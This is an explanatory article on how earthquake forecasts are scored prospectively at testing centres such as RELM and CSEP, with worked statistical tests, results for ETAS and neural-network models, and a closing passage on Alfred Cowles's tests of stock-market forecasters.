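An earthquake forecast testing centre is a computer system that stores forecasts, or the programs that produce them, and scores them against an agreed list of earthquakes. Its own staff, rather than the forecasters, run it under rules that everyone accepted beforehand. The idea took shape in California, where in 2000 the Southern California Earthquake Center (SCEC), a research consortium, and the US Geological Survey backed a working group called Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM).

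RELM's members had rival models of where earthquakes would strike in California and how often. Some extrapolated from past earthquakes, others from the slow deformation of the ground or the slip rates of faults. In *Earthquake Likelihood Model Testing*, Schorlemmer, Gerstenberger and colleagues (2007) planned to check each model against the earthquakes that occurred and to compare every pair of models. They planned the comparisons because the group had no null hypothesis that everyone accepted as a baseline.

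The RELM test ran for five years from 1 January 2006. *Implications of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models test of earthquake forecasts* calls it the first competitive comparison of prospective earthquake forecasts. In January 2006, SCEC also began building a permanent successor with money from the W. M. Keck Foundation. This was CSEP, the network that later ran the Italian experiment. CSEP's first testing centre opened at SCEC on 1 September 2007, according to Liukis, Schorlemmer and colleagues in *Current developments and results of the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*. SCEC's *Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP)* lists centres in California, New Zealand, Japan, China and Europe, with 442 models under test.

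RELM set four goals for the centre's design. A controlled environment means the centre records when each model arrives, gives all models the same data and scores them only on later earthquakes. Transparency means outsiders can read the code and the rules. Comparability means competing models forecast the same earthquakes in the same format. Reproducibility means staff keep every input so that anyone can recompute a score years later.

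### The rules, step by step

Participants begin by agreeing on what the models have to forecast. *RELM Testing Center* (Schorlemmer and Gerstenberger, 2007) lists the choices as the area and its grid, the forecast period, the range of magnitudes, the earthquake catalogues and the treatment of aftershocks. Each combination defines a class, and the centre compares models only within their class. Japanese seismologists met in May 2009 and adopted the Californian rules wherever these applied, according to *CSEP Testing Center and the first results of the earthquake forecast testing* (2012). They chose three regions and four forecast periods, from one day to three years, which made twelve experiments. Settling these choices beforehand prevents disputes like the one over the seismic gap map.

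A testing centre needs a rule for aftershocks. RELM had separate classes for models that forecast every earthquake and models that forecast only main shocks. But Eberhard, Zechar and Wiemer (2012) point out in *A prospective earthquake forecast experiment in the western Pacific* that no known physical property separates a main shock from an aftershock, and different methods of removing aftershocks give different lists of main shocks. Participants in the western Pacific experiment therefore agreed at the start to count every earthquake above the minimum size, so that no modeller could later dismiss an earthquake that didn't fit the forecast by calling it an aftershock.

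The organisers then cut the region into cells. RELM covered California and a margin around it with 7,682 cells, each 0.1° of latitude by 0.1° of longitude, or roughly 11 by 9 kilometres. It also cut the magnitude scale into 41 steps, from 4.95 up to an open-ended top step starting at 8.95. Together these make almost 315,000 bins, and a modeller who covered the whole region had to give an expected number of earthquakes for each. Most of the numbers are tiny. An entry of 0.0001 means the modeller expects one earthquake of that size in that cell in 10,000 forecast periods.

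A grid stops modellers from stretching the place or size of a forecast afterwards to claim a hit. They also have to avoid forecasting zero expected earthquakes in any cell, however safe they consider it, because a single earthquake there would invalidate the whole forecast. In the same way, one wrong forecast of 100% gives an infinite log score. Eberhard and colleagues found cells with zero expected earthquakes in one western Pacific model. RELM left out models that raise alarms or forecast the rupture of whole faults, because it could not score them in this format. SCEC still describes fault-by-fault forecasts as a challenge for the centres.

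For the longest forecasts, such as RELM's five-year ones, modellers could submit tables of numbers that stayed the same throughout. A daily forecast has to take account of yesterday's earthquakes, so the modeller submits a program instead. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff in California installed each program, checked that it was stable and then ran it every day without the modeller. At midnight, universal time, each program used the earthquakes recorded so far to forecast the next 24 hours. By August 2018, 27 models had produced 51,625 next-day forecasts (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026, *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*). Because modellers have no access to the installed program, they can't adjust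 it, deliberately or not, to suit the latest earthquakes.

The Japanese centre also names a learning catalogue, which models may use as input, and a testing catalogue, against which it scores them. This stops modellers from each choosing the list that suits them. Both catalogues come from the Japan Meteorological Agency. Nobody may use data from before 1965, because the agency had not finished recalculating the older magnitudes. First reports often get an earthquake's location wrong, and a good forecast could lose credit if a report put the earthquake in the next cell. The centre therefore waits six months before scoring, while the agency's analysts revise the records by hand.

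The catalogue also has to be complete. If instruments missed some of the smaller earthquakes, a model that correctly expected them would seem to have forecast too many. Eberhard and colleagues estimated that the western Pacific catalogue was complete above magnitude 5.4, and the experiment counted only earthquakes of 5.8 or more. They also found that errors in location and size could have had only a fairly small effect on their results.

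Nobody can edit a forecast once its test has begun, even to correct a mistake. Otherwise, modellers could quietly replace their failed forecasts, and the record would soon contain only the versions that worked. After the first round in Japan, the centre and the modeller J. D. Zechar realised that one of his programs contained an error. The program had forecast about 149 earthquakes across Japan, and 115 occurred. They published the poor result anyway, and the corrected program competed only in later rounds. RELM had handled a faulty five-year forecast similarly. It kept the original in its group and put the corrected version in a new one, where every model's test started on the date of the correction.

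Finally, software scores every forecast on schedule, so the centre records false alarms whether or not anyone finds them interesting.

### Does the forecast fit the earthquakes?

A centre runs consistency tests to check whether a forecast fits the earthquakes that occurred, and comparison tests to see which of two forecasts did better. A poor model can still win every comparison if its rivals are worse.

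In a consistency test, testers suppose that the forecast is correct and work out what results they should then expect. If the real result is far outside that range, the forecast fails. The calculation usually relies on the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur when they strike independently at a steady average rate. If a modeller expects λ earthquakes, the probability of observing exactly ω is

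P(ω | λ) = λ^ω × e^(−λ) / ω!

The number test, or N-test, uses only the total number of earthquakes. Testers add up the expected numbers in all the bins and calculate two probabilities:

δ₁ = the probability of at least as many earthquakes as occurred

δ₂ = the probability of at most as many earthquakes as occurred

A very small δ₁ means the forecast was too low, and a very small δ₂ means it was too high. The forecast fails a two-sided 5% test if either is below 0.025. Suppose a model expects 10 earthquakes and 16 occur. The probability of 16 or more is about 0.049, so the model passes. If 18 occur, the probability of 18 or more is about 0.014, so the model fails. Any total from 4 to 17 would pass.

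RELM at first used only δ₂, and rejected a forecast if δ₂ was very low or very high. Zechar, Gerstenberger and Rhoades, in *Likelihood-based tests for evaluating earthquake forecasts*, show how this rule can reject a good forecast where few earthquakes are expected. If a model expects 0.0015 earthquakes and none occurs, δ₂ is 0.9985. The model failed under the old rule, even though zero earthquakes was by far the most likely result. It passes when both probabilities are used, because the probability of at least zero earthquakes is 1.

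Passing a test is weak evidence that a forecast is accurate when earthquakes are few. A forecast of 10 earthquakes would still pass about three times in four if the true average were 15. In a test ten times as large, a forecast of 100 would fail about 99% of the time if the true average were 150. Zechar and colleagues want testers to publish estimates like these along with their results.

To judge place and size as well, testers calculate a log-likelihood, which is the log score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better. They add it up over all the bins:

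log-likelihood = Σ (−λ + ω ln λ − ln ω!)

The total log-likelihood means little by itself because it depends on the number of bins and earthquakes. In the likelihood test, or L-test, a computer therefore simulates thousands of earthquake catalogues, assuming the forecast is true, and calculates the log-likelihood of each. If the real catalogue scores lower than nearly all of them, the forecast fails.

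The L-test result turned out to depend mostly on the total number of earthquakes. As a check, the Japanese centre included a forecast with the right total spread at random over places and magnitudes. This forecast passed the L-test in all three regions, although it contained no information about where earthquakes occur. Werner, Zechar and colleagues, who had tested the Italian forecasts on past earthquakes, replaced the L-test with a conditional version in which every imaginary catalogue has the same number of earthquakes as the real one, so a model can't pass just by getting the total right.

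The space test, or S-test, ignores magnitude and scales the forecast to match the observed number of earthquakes. Suppose a region has only two cells, a model puts 90% of its expected earthquakes in cell A and 10% in cell B, and three earthquakes occur. If the model is correct, there is a 72.9% chance that all three strike A, a 24.3% chance that one strikes B, a 2.7% chance that two do and a 0.1% chance that all three do. If two strike B, the model fails at the 5% level, because the chance of a fit that bad or worse is only 2.8%. If just one strikes B, that chance is 27.1% and the model passes.

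Testers don't reject a forecast for fitting better than expected. This can happen when earthquakes strike only the cells with the highest expected numbers, which suggests that the modeller spread too many earthquakes over the other cells. A forecast that concentrated more of them in the cells that were struck would score higher in a comparison test.

The magnitude test, or M-test, compares the forecast distribution of earthquake magnitudes with the observed one, as the S-test does for locations. It rarely distinguishes between models because nearly all of them use the Gutenberg–Richter law, under which the number of earthquakes falls smoothly as magnitude increases. Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022) left the test out of *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* for this reason.

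The more tests are run on a model, the more likely it is to fail one by chance. A correct model has about a 19% chance of failing at least one of four independent tests at the 5% level. In 2010 CSEP still rejected any forecast that failed a single test, and Werner, Zechar and colleagues argued for one significance level covering all the tests jointly. By 2022, according to Bayona and colleagues, CSEP treated a failure as a sign of a possible mismatch and did not formally reject the forecast. They also found that the space test and the conditional L-test nearly duplicate each other, while the number test is independent of both. They therefore counted the three as two tests and also reported results at a stricter 2.5% level.

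### When earthquakes come in clusters

The Poisson distribution assumes that earthquakes are independent, but they cluster. Across Japan, the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more per quarter has averaged 128.4 since 1990, with a standard deviation of 54.9. A Poisson distribution with that average would have a standard deviation of 11.3. A model that forecast the long-run average exactly would therefore fail the number test in many ordinary quarters.

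Testers now often also run the number test with a negative binomial distribution, which has an extra parameter for the spread. In the earlier example, doubling the variance of the 10-earthquake forecast from 10 to 20 raises the probability of 18 or more earthquakes from 1.4% to 6.1%, so the model passes. Bayona and colleagues (2026) found that two of the 21 main next-day models in California passed the Poisson version over the whole experiment, while all but one passed the negative binomial version.

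The wider range is more realistic, but it makes the test easier to pass. A tester who chose the variance after seeing the results could make almost any model pass. Bayona and colleagues avoided this in their 2022 study by estimating the variance from earthquakes up to the end of 2010, for a test period that began in 2011.

Clusters also distort the space test. On 28 December 2016, three earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 to 5.6 struck a single cell near Hawthorne, Nevada. The benchmark model's log-likelihood in that cell was about −20, because the Poisson formula treats the three earthquakes as independent events. Bayona and colleagues also used a simpler calculation that counts only whether a cell had any earthquakes. If a model expects λ earthquakes in a cell, the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). This calculation raised the score to about −6.

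### Which of two forecasts is better?

RELM's comparison test, the ratio test or R-test, proved hard to interpret. Testers assumed that one model was correct and checked whether its advantage over a rival was smaller than expected. Sometimes the test rejected each of two models in favour of the other. Eberhard and colleagues explain that it is another consistency test, since a failure by one model does not show that its rival is better. *Efficient testing of earthquake forecasting models* (Rhoades, Schorlemmer and colleagues, 2010) proposed alternatives, and testers now mostly use comparisons based on information gain.

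Information gain is the average advantage in log score, as in the earlier coin example. For each earthquake that occurred, testers find its bin and divide model A's expected number there by model B's. They take the natural logarithm of each ratio, average over all N earthquakes and correct for any difference in the totals:

information gain per earthquake = (1/N) Σ ln(λ_A / λ_B) − (N_A − N_B) / N

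Here N_A and N_B are the total numbers of earthquakes that the two models expected. Suppose three earthquakes occur and both models expected three.

| Earthquake | Model A's rate divided by model B's | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Average | | 0.37 |

The totals are equal, so the correction is zero and the information gain is about 0.37 per earthquake. Raising e to that power gives a probability gain of about 1.4, which means that model A's rates in the bins where earthquakes struck were about 1.4 times model B's, on a geometric average.

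The correction for totals stops a modeller from winning by forecasting more earthquakes everywhere. If A's author doubled every number in the forecast, each ratio would double and the average logarithm would rise to 1.06. But A's total would be six earthquakes to B's three, so the correction would subtract 1 and leave a gain of only 0.06.

Three earthquakes are far too few to show that A is better. In the T-test, testers calculate the standard deviation s of the logarithms and give a 95% range for the gain of

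gain ± t × s / √N

where t depends on the number of earthquakes. With three earthquakes t is 4.3, s is 0.94 and the range runs from about −2.0 to 2.7, so B could easily be the better model. If the average and the spread stayed the same, it would take about 28 earthquakes for the range to exclude zero. The T-test assumes that the logarithms follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution. Testers therefore often add the W-test, which needs only a symmetrical distribution but is less likely to detect a real difference.

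*Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) shows that the T-test finds a difference between equally good models more often than it should. The paper recommends using the total information gain, without dividing by the number of earthquakes. This turns the T-test into the Diebold–Mariano test, which economists developed to compare forecasts.

Information gain also depends on the choice of model B, just as Finley's skill depended on the baseline. RELM had no agreed baseline, but later testers supplied some. The lowest was the random forecast in Japan. A model such as TripleS is a more demanding baseline. Zechar and Thomas Jordan designed it as a reference for more elaborate models, and it only smooths past earthquakes over the map.

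### From testing centres to shared software

The Californian centre ran entirely on one server at the University of Southern California. The server had to finish each day's forecasts within 24 hours, and staff could fill gaps in the record only when it was free. By October 2017 the archives were incomplete for four of the nineteen groups of forecasts, and Maechling, Silva and colleagues expected catching up to take months (*CSEP 2.0*, 2017). The centre had accumulated about 10 terabytes of files, and its operators thought it was reaching its limits.

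The design also made it hard for outsiders to check the work. Iturrieta, Savran and colleagues (2026) write in *floatCSEP* that the old centres tied their data management to particular machines, so independent researchers often needed advanced technical skills to reproduce an experiment. RELM's goal of keeping tight control over the models had come into conflict with its goal of making results reproducible.

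In response, CSEP's developers released pyCSEP in September 2022. This free library for the Python programming language contains the standard tests, so modellers can run them on their own computers. But pyCSEP doesn't run other people's models, keep the earthquake data up to date or manage an experiment from start to finish, so the developers wrote floatCSEP to do this. An organiser lists the region, period, models and tests in a short text file. The program then runs each model in an isolated software environment, fetches the earthquake data, scores the forecasts and produces a report. Another researcher with the same file can rerun the experiment and compare the results. EFEHR's *European Forecast Testing Center*, a service for European earthquake researchers, says that its developers are using floatCSEP to set up new experiments in Italy, Switzerland and Europe as a whole.

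Staff at the old centres kept modellers away from the forecasts, a safeguard that software alone can't provide. A modeller with pyCSEP could test twenty versions of a model in private and publish only the best. Savran, Iturrieta and colleagues (2023) still insist that organisers fix every part of an experiment before any evaluation begins. Outsiders can check this only if the organisers publish the settings and forecasts, with a reliable date, before the earthquakes happen.

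The same caution applies to the Californian archive, which Serafini and colleagues have released as a benchmark for new models. The centre made these forecasts before the earthquakes happened, but anyone building a model to beat them today can look up every earthquake in the test. A better score would therefore be a retrospective result until the model had also forecast new earthquakes.

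## What the earthquake forecast tests have found

The Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) project ran a five-year test of earthquake forecasts in California that ended on 1 January 2011. *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I* (Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues, 2013) scored 17 forecasts against the 31 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more that struck the region during the test. One of the simplest forecasts, by Agnès Helmstetter, Yan Kagan and David Jackson, came first whether or not aftershocks were counted. They took the earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more since 1981, smoothed them over the map and assumed that larger earthquakes would strike where small ones were common.

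*Prospectively Evaluating the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (Strader, Schneider and colleagues, 2016) found that ten of the 13 forecasts covering only main shocks passed every consistency test. With so few earthquakes, though, a forecast can be quite inaccurate and still pass. *Evaluating the RELM Test Results* (Sachs, Lee and colleagues, 2012) compared five of the forecasts with chance, on a scale where a random forecast scores 0.00286 and a perfect one scores 1. The best forecast averaged 0.0284, about ten times the random score but far below a perfect one.

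The amount of data probably explains much of the smoothed map's success. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more outnumber those of 4.95 or more by about 900 to one, so a few decades of small earthquakes show which places are active. Liukis, Werner and colleagues (2016), in *Recent Achievements of the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*, also found that earthquakes as small as magnitude 2.5 help to forecast those above magnitude 5. Modellers who started from fault slip rates had to assume how much of the slip would be released in earthquakes, and how large those earthquakes would be. A similar assumption contributed to the failure of Nishenko's seismic gap forecast.

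When Strader and colleagues extended the test to 2016, they found that several RELM forecasts had overestimated the number of earthquakes. Helmstetter's map still had a higher information gain than two official US hazard models. Testers now use a version of it as a baseline for new Californian models.

### Forecasting aftershocks

A smoothed map gives the same forecast every day, but the chance of an earthquake rises sharply just after another one. The standard way to forecast this is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, which the Japanese statistician Yosihiko Ogata introduced in 1988. It treats earthquakes like infections, in which each case can cause others that cause more in turn. The expected rate of earthquakes at time t is

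rate(t) = μ + Σ k(mᵢ) × g(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is a constant background rate, and the sum runs over every past earthquake i. The term k grows exponentially with the earthquake's magnitude, and g shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the time since it struck. If a large earthquake sets off ten aftershocks of magnitude 4 or more on the first day, the model forecasts about one a day by the tenth day, plus any that the aftershocks set off themselves. The model takes earthquake sizes from the Gutenberg–Richter law, under which ten expected earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more imply one of magnitude 5 or more and 0.01 of magnitude 7 or more. The chance of one that large on the first day is therefore about 1%.

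The largest prospective test of such models is the Californian next-day experiment of 2007 to 2018, whose forecasts Bayona and colleagues scored against 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. An ETAS model forecast 678 earthquakes over 11 years, and 579 occurred. A version of STEP, a similar model that adjusts to each earthquake sequence as data come in, forecast 254 over about eight years, and 246 occurred. Fifteen of the 21 main models also passed the test for earthquake locations.

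Bayona and colleagues then measured how much the best model in each period gained over the unchanging smoothed map. The last column shows the approximate probability gain that each figure implies.

| Period | Best model's information gain | Rate in struck cells, as a multiple of the fixed map's |
|---|---|---|
| Aug 2007 – Jan 2009 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| Jan 2009 – Sep 2010 | 5.85 | 350 |
| Sep 2010 – Jul 2012 | 2.12 | 8 |
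| Jul – Oct 2012 | 0.81 (not significant) | 2 |
| Jan 2013 – Jul 2016 | 4.16 | 64 |
| Oct 2016 – Aug 2018 | 1.91 | 7 |

The gain was largest when large earthquakes set off long aftershock sequences, as the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake did in April 2010. It was smallest in the summer of 2012, when a swarm of earthquakes with no dominant shock struck near Brawley.

The same models gave no useful warning of the large earthquakes themselves. All of them forecast too few earthquakes for the days when El Mayor–Cucapah, the Brawley swarm and two other large Californian earthquakes began. The midnight forecast gives a large earthquake a very low probability unless the area is already unusually active.

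The probabilities are low because large earthquakes are rare. At the rate of 597 earthquakes in 11 years, the Gutenberg–Richter law implies one of magnitude 7 or more about every 21 years, or a chance of about 1 in 7,600 on any given day. Even if a model multiplied that chance by 100, it would be only 1.3%. An emergency service could use that number, but an evacuation ordered at that level would be a false alarm about 75 times out of 76. The models have shown modest skill at assigning probabilities, mostly for aftershocks, but none in these tests has reliably predicted individual large earthquakes.

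Results elsewhere are similar but less consistent. In the first three-month round of tests in Japan, nine models forecast earthquakes for the whole country, and a version of ETAS was significantly more informative than the rest. *CSEP Testing Center and the first results* reports that in the mainland region, two other models each forecast about 31 earthquakes, and 15 occurred. In the Kanto region around Tokyo, every model failed at least one test. The most informative model there was another simple map of where small earthquakes had been frequent.

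In New Zealand, the ETAS forecast matched the number of earthquakes in the six months after the magnitude 7.1 Darfield earthquake of 2010, a period that included the deadly Christchurch earthquake. After the 2016 Kaikōura earthquake, ETAS forecast significantly too many earthquakes, partly because a change in how the agency measured magnitudes had biased the model.

Liukis and colleagues report that some physics-based models, which calculate how one earthquake changes the stress on nearby faults, beat ETAS in a retrospective test on the Darfield sequence. Such models seldom beat ETAS in prospective tests, according to Zhu (2026), in *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models*. Ground deformation data have helped more at the global scale. GEAR1, a worldwide model that combines a smoothed map of past earthquakes with measurements of strain, has outperformed models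 based on either one alone in prospective tests.

### How public agencies use the forecasts

Italy's National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology has produced a forecast every midnight since 2013, and another after each earthquake of magnitude 3.5 or more. Each forecast gives the probability of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in the coming week. It combines ETAS, STEP and a third clustering model, each with its own weight. Bayona and colleagues describe the forecasts' agreement with later earthquakes as good overall, with two exceptions. In the 2012 Emilia sequence, STEP concentrated its forecast in too small an area, as it did in California. In the 2016–2017 Amatrice–Norcia sequence, the models forecast too few earthquakes, probably because instruments miss many small shocks just after a large one. The agency applied a correction straight away.

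New Zealand's geoscience agency has published forecasts after major earthquakes since 2010, combining models that forecast hours ahead with others that forecast decades ahead. The US Geological Survey issues automatic aftershock forecasts from the older Reasenberg–Jones model, in which aftershocks don't trigger further aftershocks, and is developing a replacement based on ETAS. The Survey already runs a version of ETAS by hand for complicated sequences and for foreign earthquakes that it estimates have killed more than 100 people.

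### The machine-learning trial in China

In 2023 the University of Texas at Austin announced that an AI system had "correctly predicted 70% of earthquakes a week before they happened" in a 30-week trial. Yangkang Chen and colleagues had trained random forests, a standard method that combines many decision trees, on ground vibrations and electromagnetic readings from 150 stations in south-western China. Each week the system predicted whether an earthquake of magnitude 3.5 or more would strike the following week, and if so, where and how large it would be. UT Austin's *AI-Driven Earthquake Forecasting Shows Promise in Trials* (2023) lists 14 hits, one miss and eight false alarms. If the system made one forecast a week, it correctly predicted no such earthquake in the other seven weeks.

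| | Earthquake | No earthquake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake predicted | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| None predicted | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 15 | 15 | 30 |

The 70% matches the share of weeks that the system called correctly, 21 of 30. It predicted 14 of the 15 earthquakes, or 93%, but it raised an alarm in 22 of the 30 weeks.

Someone who predicted an earthquake every week would have been right 15 times, and someone who issued 22 alarms at random would have been right about 15 times on average. Against either baseline the system's skill is 1 − 9/15 = 0.40, slightly more than the 0.355 that Doolittle calculated for Sergeant Finley's forecasts. Random alarms would get 14 or more hits only about 1.8% of the time, which looks like evidence of real skill.

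But the system competed against 600 others. If 600 people had each issued 22 random alarms, about ten of them would have done as well. The team's best evidence that its result was not luck is its consistency. Bureau of Economic Geology's *Bureau Team Wins International Earthquake Forecasting Competition* reports that it came second in 2021 and first in 2022, which would rarely happen by luck. The competition also ran in real time, and every team had the same data and scoring criterion.

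The successful forecasts were less precise than they sound. The system placed earthquakes to within about 200 miles, and a circle of that radius covers more ground than Italy. In *An AI-Assisted Real-Time Earthquake Forecasting Case Study in China*, Chen, Saad and colleagues (2024) report a magnitude error of less than 0.5. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, nine in ten earthquakes above magnitude 3.5 are below 4.5, so guessing 4.0 every time would usually come as close. The training data contain more than 120 earthquakes above magnitude 3.5 in just over four years, or about one every 13 days.

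A fairer baseline would be a smoothed map combined with ETAS, scored on the same 30 weeks. Comparing against it would show whether the vibrations and electromagnetic readings improve on forecasts made from past earthquakes alone. The US Geological Survey told Communications of the ACM that it was "too soon to say whether this is a breakthrough" (*Can We Predict Earthquakes?*).

### Neural networks against ETAS

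Neural networks have also had trouble beating simple baselines. In 2018 researchers trained one to forecast aftershock locations from the change in stress around a fault, and it beat the classical stress rule. Zhu recounts that a year later two other researchers matched its accuracy with a two-parameter model.

Most recent work uses neural point processes, which replace the fixed formulas of ETAS with a neural network. The network learns from past earthquakes how likely the next one is at each time and place. *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) tested five of these models on Californian earthquakes. All five had earlier favourable results, but nobody had compared them with ETAS, and in these tests none outperformed it.

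Part of the reason was the dataset many earlier papers had used. It covered Japan and alternated training periods with test periods, so a network could train on aftershocks and then get credit for "forecasting" the earthquakes just before them. Its makers had also removed the earthquakes from the months around the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake of 2011 as outliers, although these are the ones people most need forecasts for.

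Stockman and colleagues also ran CSEP's daily tests on ETAS and the two networks that could simulate whole days of earthquakes. The table shows the percentage of days each forecast passed.

| Region and test | ETAS | SMASH | DSTPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, number | 95.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 |
| California, location | 92.0 | 68.6 | 88.6 |
| Southern California, number | 92.6 | 69.6 | 27.4 |
| Southern California, location | 88.3 | 51.1 | 6.1 |

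The five neural networks came closest to matching ETAS in quiet periods and did worst after large earthquakes. None of them used the magnitudes of past earthquakes, which ETAS relies on heavily, and some used only the previous 20 events. The results are therefore stronger evidence against those designs than against neural networks in general.

Models from 2026 do better. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, fed the output of ETAS into a neural network. The combination beat ETAS at forecasting when earthquakes would occur in the Amatrice–Norcia sequence and in five Californian catalogues. It did not consistently improve magnitude forecasts, and it doesn't forecast location. Zhu's QuakeGen uses diffusion, the method behind many image generators, to draw many possible maps of the coming earthquakes. It beat the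 US Geological Survey's Reasenberg–Jones forecast on aftershock sequences worldwide, but only matched ETAS on daily forecasts in southern California. Both tests used earthquakes that had already happened, so the models still need a prospective test.

*Nowcasting earthquakes with QuakeGPT off Hokkaido and Tohoku, Japan* (Nanjo, Yazbeck and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a retrospective test can go wrong. QuakeGPT is a neural network that extrapolates an index of earthquake potential, which rises when small earthquakes become less frequent. In its developers' published code, the value computed for a month could depend on the true values for that month and later ones. The developers had also used the test data to choose which version of the network to keep. Nanjo and colleagues, who include one of the original developers, corrected both faults and compared the network with a persistence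 baseline.

The corrected network tracked the index closely from month to month, except when a new burst of earthquakes began. The index itself tended to be higher in the year before an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 or more, but the researchers had weighted its components using the same large earthquakes on which they evaluated it. About half of all months in the region fall in the year before such an earthquake anyway.

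### Flaws in the tests, and the repairs

Large earthquakes are too rare to separate good models from bad ones quickly. In the earlier worked example, testers needed about 28 earthquakes to tell two models apart. At RELM's rate, California would have 28 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more in four and a half years. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, it would take about 50 years to have 28 of magnitude 6 or more, and about 500 years for magnitude 7 or more. Testers therefore have to assume that a model that does well on moderate earthquakes will also do well on large ones.

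Global tests shorten the wait for large earthquakes, because about 15 of magnitude 7 or more occur worldwide each year. Researchers can also run pseudo-prospective tests, in which they step through past data and let the model use only what came before each step. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) uses this method to run 288 monthly tests on data from 2000 to 2023. However, the modellers already know which large earthquakes happened, and this can influence how they design their models.

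Besides using the wider distribution and the yes-or-no count for each cell, testers now handle clusters by accepting forecasts as simulations. The model generates, for example, 10,000 possible sets of earthquakes for each day, and testers check where the actual earthquakes fall among them. The model can then include clustering directly, and the test needs no formula for the spread.

Some testers had ranked forecasts with a flawed measure, the parimutuel gambling score, which works like a betting pool. Each forecaster stakes one unit on every cell, split between "earthquake" and "no earthquake" according to the stated probability. The forecasters then share the pool in proportion to what they bet on the outcome that occurred. In 2022 Francesco Serafini and colleagues proved that this score is in general not proper.

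With two forecasters, the one who states the true probability has the higher expected winnings. With three or more, the expected winner depends on the average of the stated probabilities. If that average is below the true probability, the forecaster who states the highest number has the highest expected winnings, however exaggerated the number is. Suppose the true probability is 10% and three forecasters state 2%, 10% and 15%. Their average is 9%, so the forecaster who states 15% has an expected gain of 0.7% of the stake, compared with 0.1% for the one who states 10%.

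Serafini's group recommended using the Brier and log scores instead, with a margin of error for any difference between two forecasts' scores. The pyCSEP software compares forecasts by information gain, which is calculated from the log score.

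## Economic forecasting and how it came to be scored

Economists can score forecasts faster than seismologists can, because growth and inflation figures come out every month or quarter and share prices change every day. They also started earlier. In the decade after the First World War, forecasting became a business in the United States. Irving Fisher of Yale, the Harvard Economic Service and Roger Babson, who published bulletins on business conditions, competed to sell forecasts to investors and companies.

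On 15 October 1929 Fisher said shares had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau". The crash began nine days later, and the Harvard service then told its subscribers that a long depression was "out of the question", according to the Richmond Fed. Almost all the leading forecasters missed the crash, as Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2013) recounts. Babson did warn of one that autumn, but he had given the same warning in each of the previous two years and, like Brady with his moving dates for Peru, was bound to be right eventually.

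### Cowles tests the market forecasters

Alfred Cowles, a stockbroker from a rich newspaper family, ran an investment service in Colorado Springs. Kapuria-Foreman writes in *The Cowles Commission* that after the 1929 crash he stopped issuing forecasts and began checking other people's. He paid for a research institute and a new journal, *Econometrica*, which published his results in its first volume in 1933.

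Cowles (1932) tested 45 agencies in *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?*, and Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle* quotes his summary. Sixteen financial services made some 7,500 recommendations between January 1928 and July 1932, and their choices did 1.43% a year worse than the average share. The shares picked by twenty fire insurance companies did 1.20% a year worse. Twenty-four publications that forecast the whole market did 4% a year worse than random forecasts would have on average. Some agencies did well, but among so many, a few would have done so by luck.

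Cowles also examined 26 years of market calls by William Peter Hamilton, the editor of the *Wall Street Journal*. Hamilton was right 45 times and wrong 45 times. Someone who followed him would have earned 12% a year, against 15.5% from holding the shares in the Dow Jones index. Dimand and Veloce's *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices* reports a later criticism that Cowles did not adjust this comparison for risk. Hamilton's follower was out of the market some of the time and so ran less risk of loss, which may have justified the lower return.

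Cowles published a longer test, *Stock Market Forecasting*, in 1944. Two readers independently graded how optimistic each forecast was. Cowles then imagined an investor who put everything into shares after a fully optimistic forecast, half after a doubtful one and nothing after a fully pessimistic one. He compared the results with a baseline of always keeping half the money in shares. If the market rose 20% in the week after a fully optimistic forecast, the investor gained 20% and the baseline 10%, which put the investor 9% ahead (1.20 / 1.10). If the next forecast was fully pessimistic and the market rose another 25%, the investor gained nothing while the baseline gained 12.5%, which left the investor about 3% behind overall.

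Over periods of up to fifteen and a half years, eleven forecasters beat this baseline by an average of 0.2% a year. The best beat it by 6.02% a year and the worst trailed it by 5.62%, which is about the symmetry that luck alone would produce. Even the 0.2% may overstate the forecasters' skill, since more than half of the 24 publications in the first study had closed by then, and those with the worst forecasts may have been the most likely to close.

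Of the 6,904 forecasts, 4,712 were optimistic and 1,085 pessimistic, although the market fell by about a third over the period. Cowles suspected that readers preferred good news and that a gloomy forecaster would lose them. But he acknowledged that the forecasters may only have been extrapolating from the previous 57 years, when shares had risen 3.8% a year before dividends.

The most successful of the eleven did impress Cowles. It had published since 1903, and following its advice would have earned 14.2% a year over 40 years, against 10.9% from holding the index. It tried to spot when the market had turned and then moved with it. Cowles found some support for this method, because in 1,200 months of share prices a rise followed a rise, or a fall followed a fall, 62.5% of the time. He warned that he had chosen the monthly interval after trying others. The figure may also be too high if the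 prices were monthly averages, which tend to keep moving in the same direction even when daily prices are random. That effect alone would give a figure of about 58%.

### Large models and simple rules

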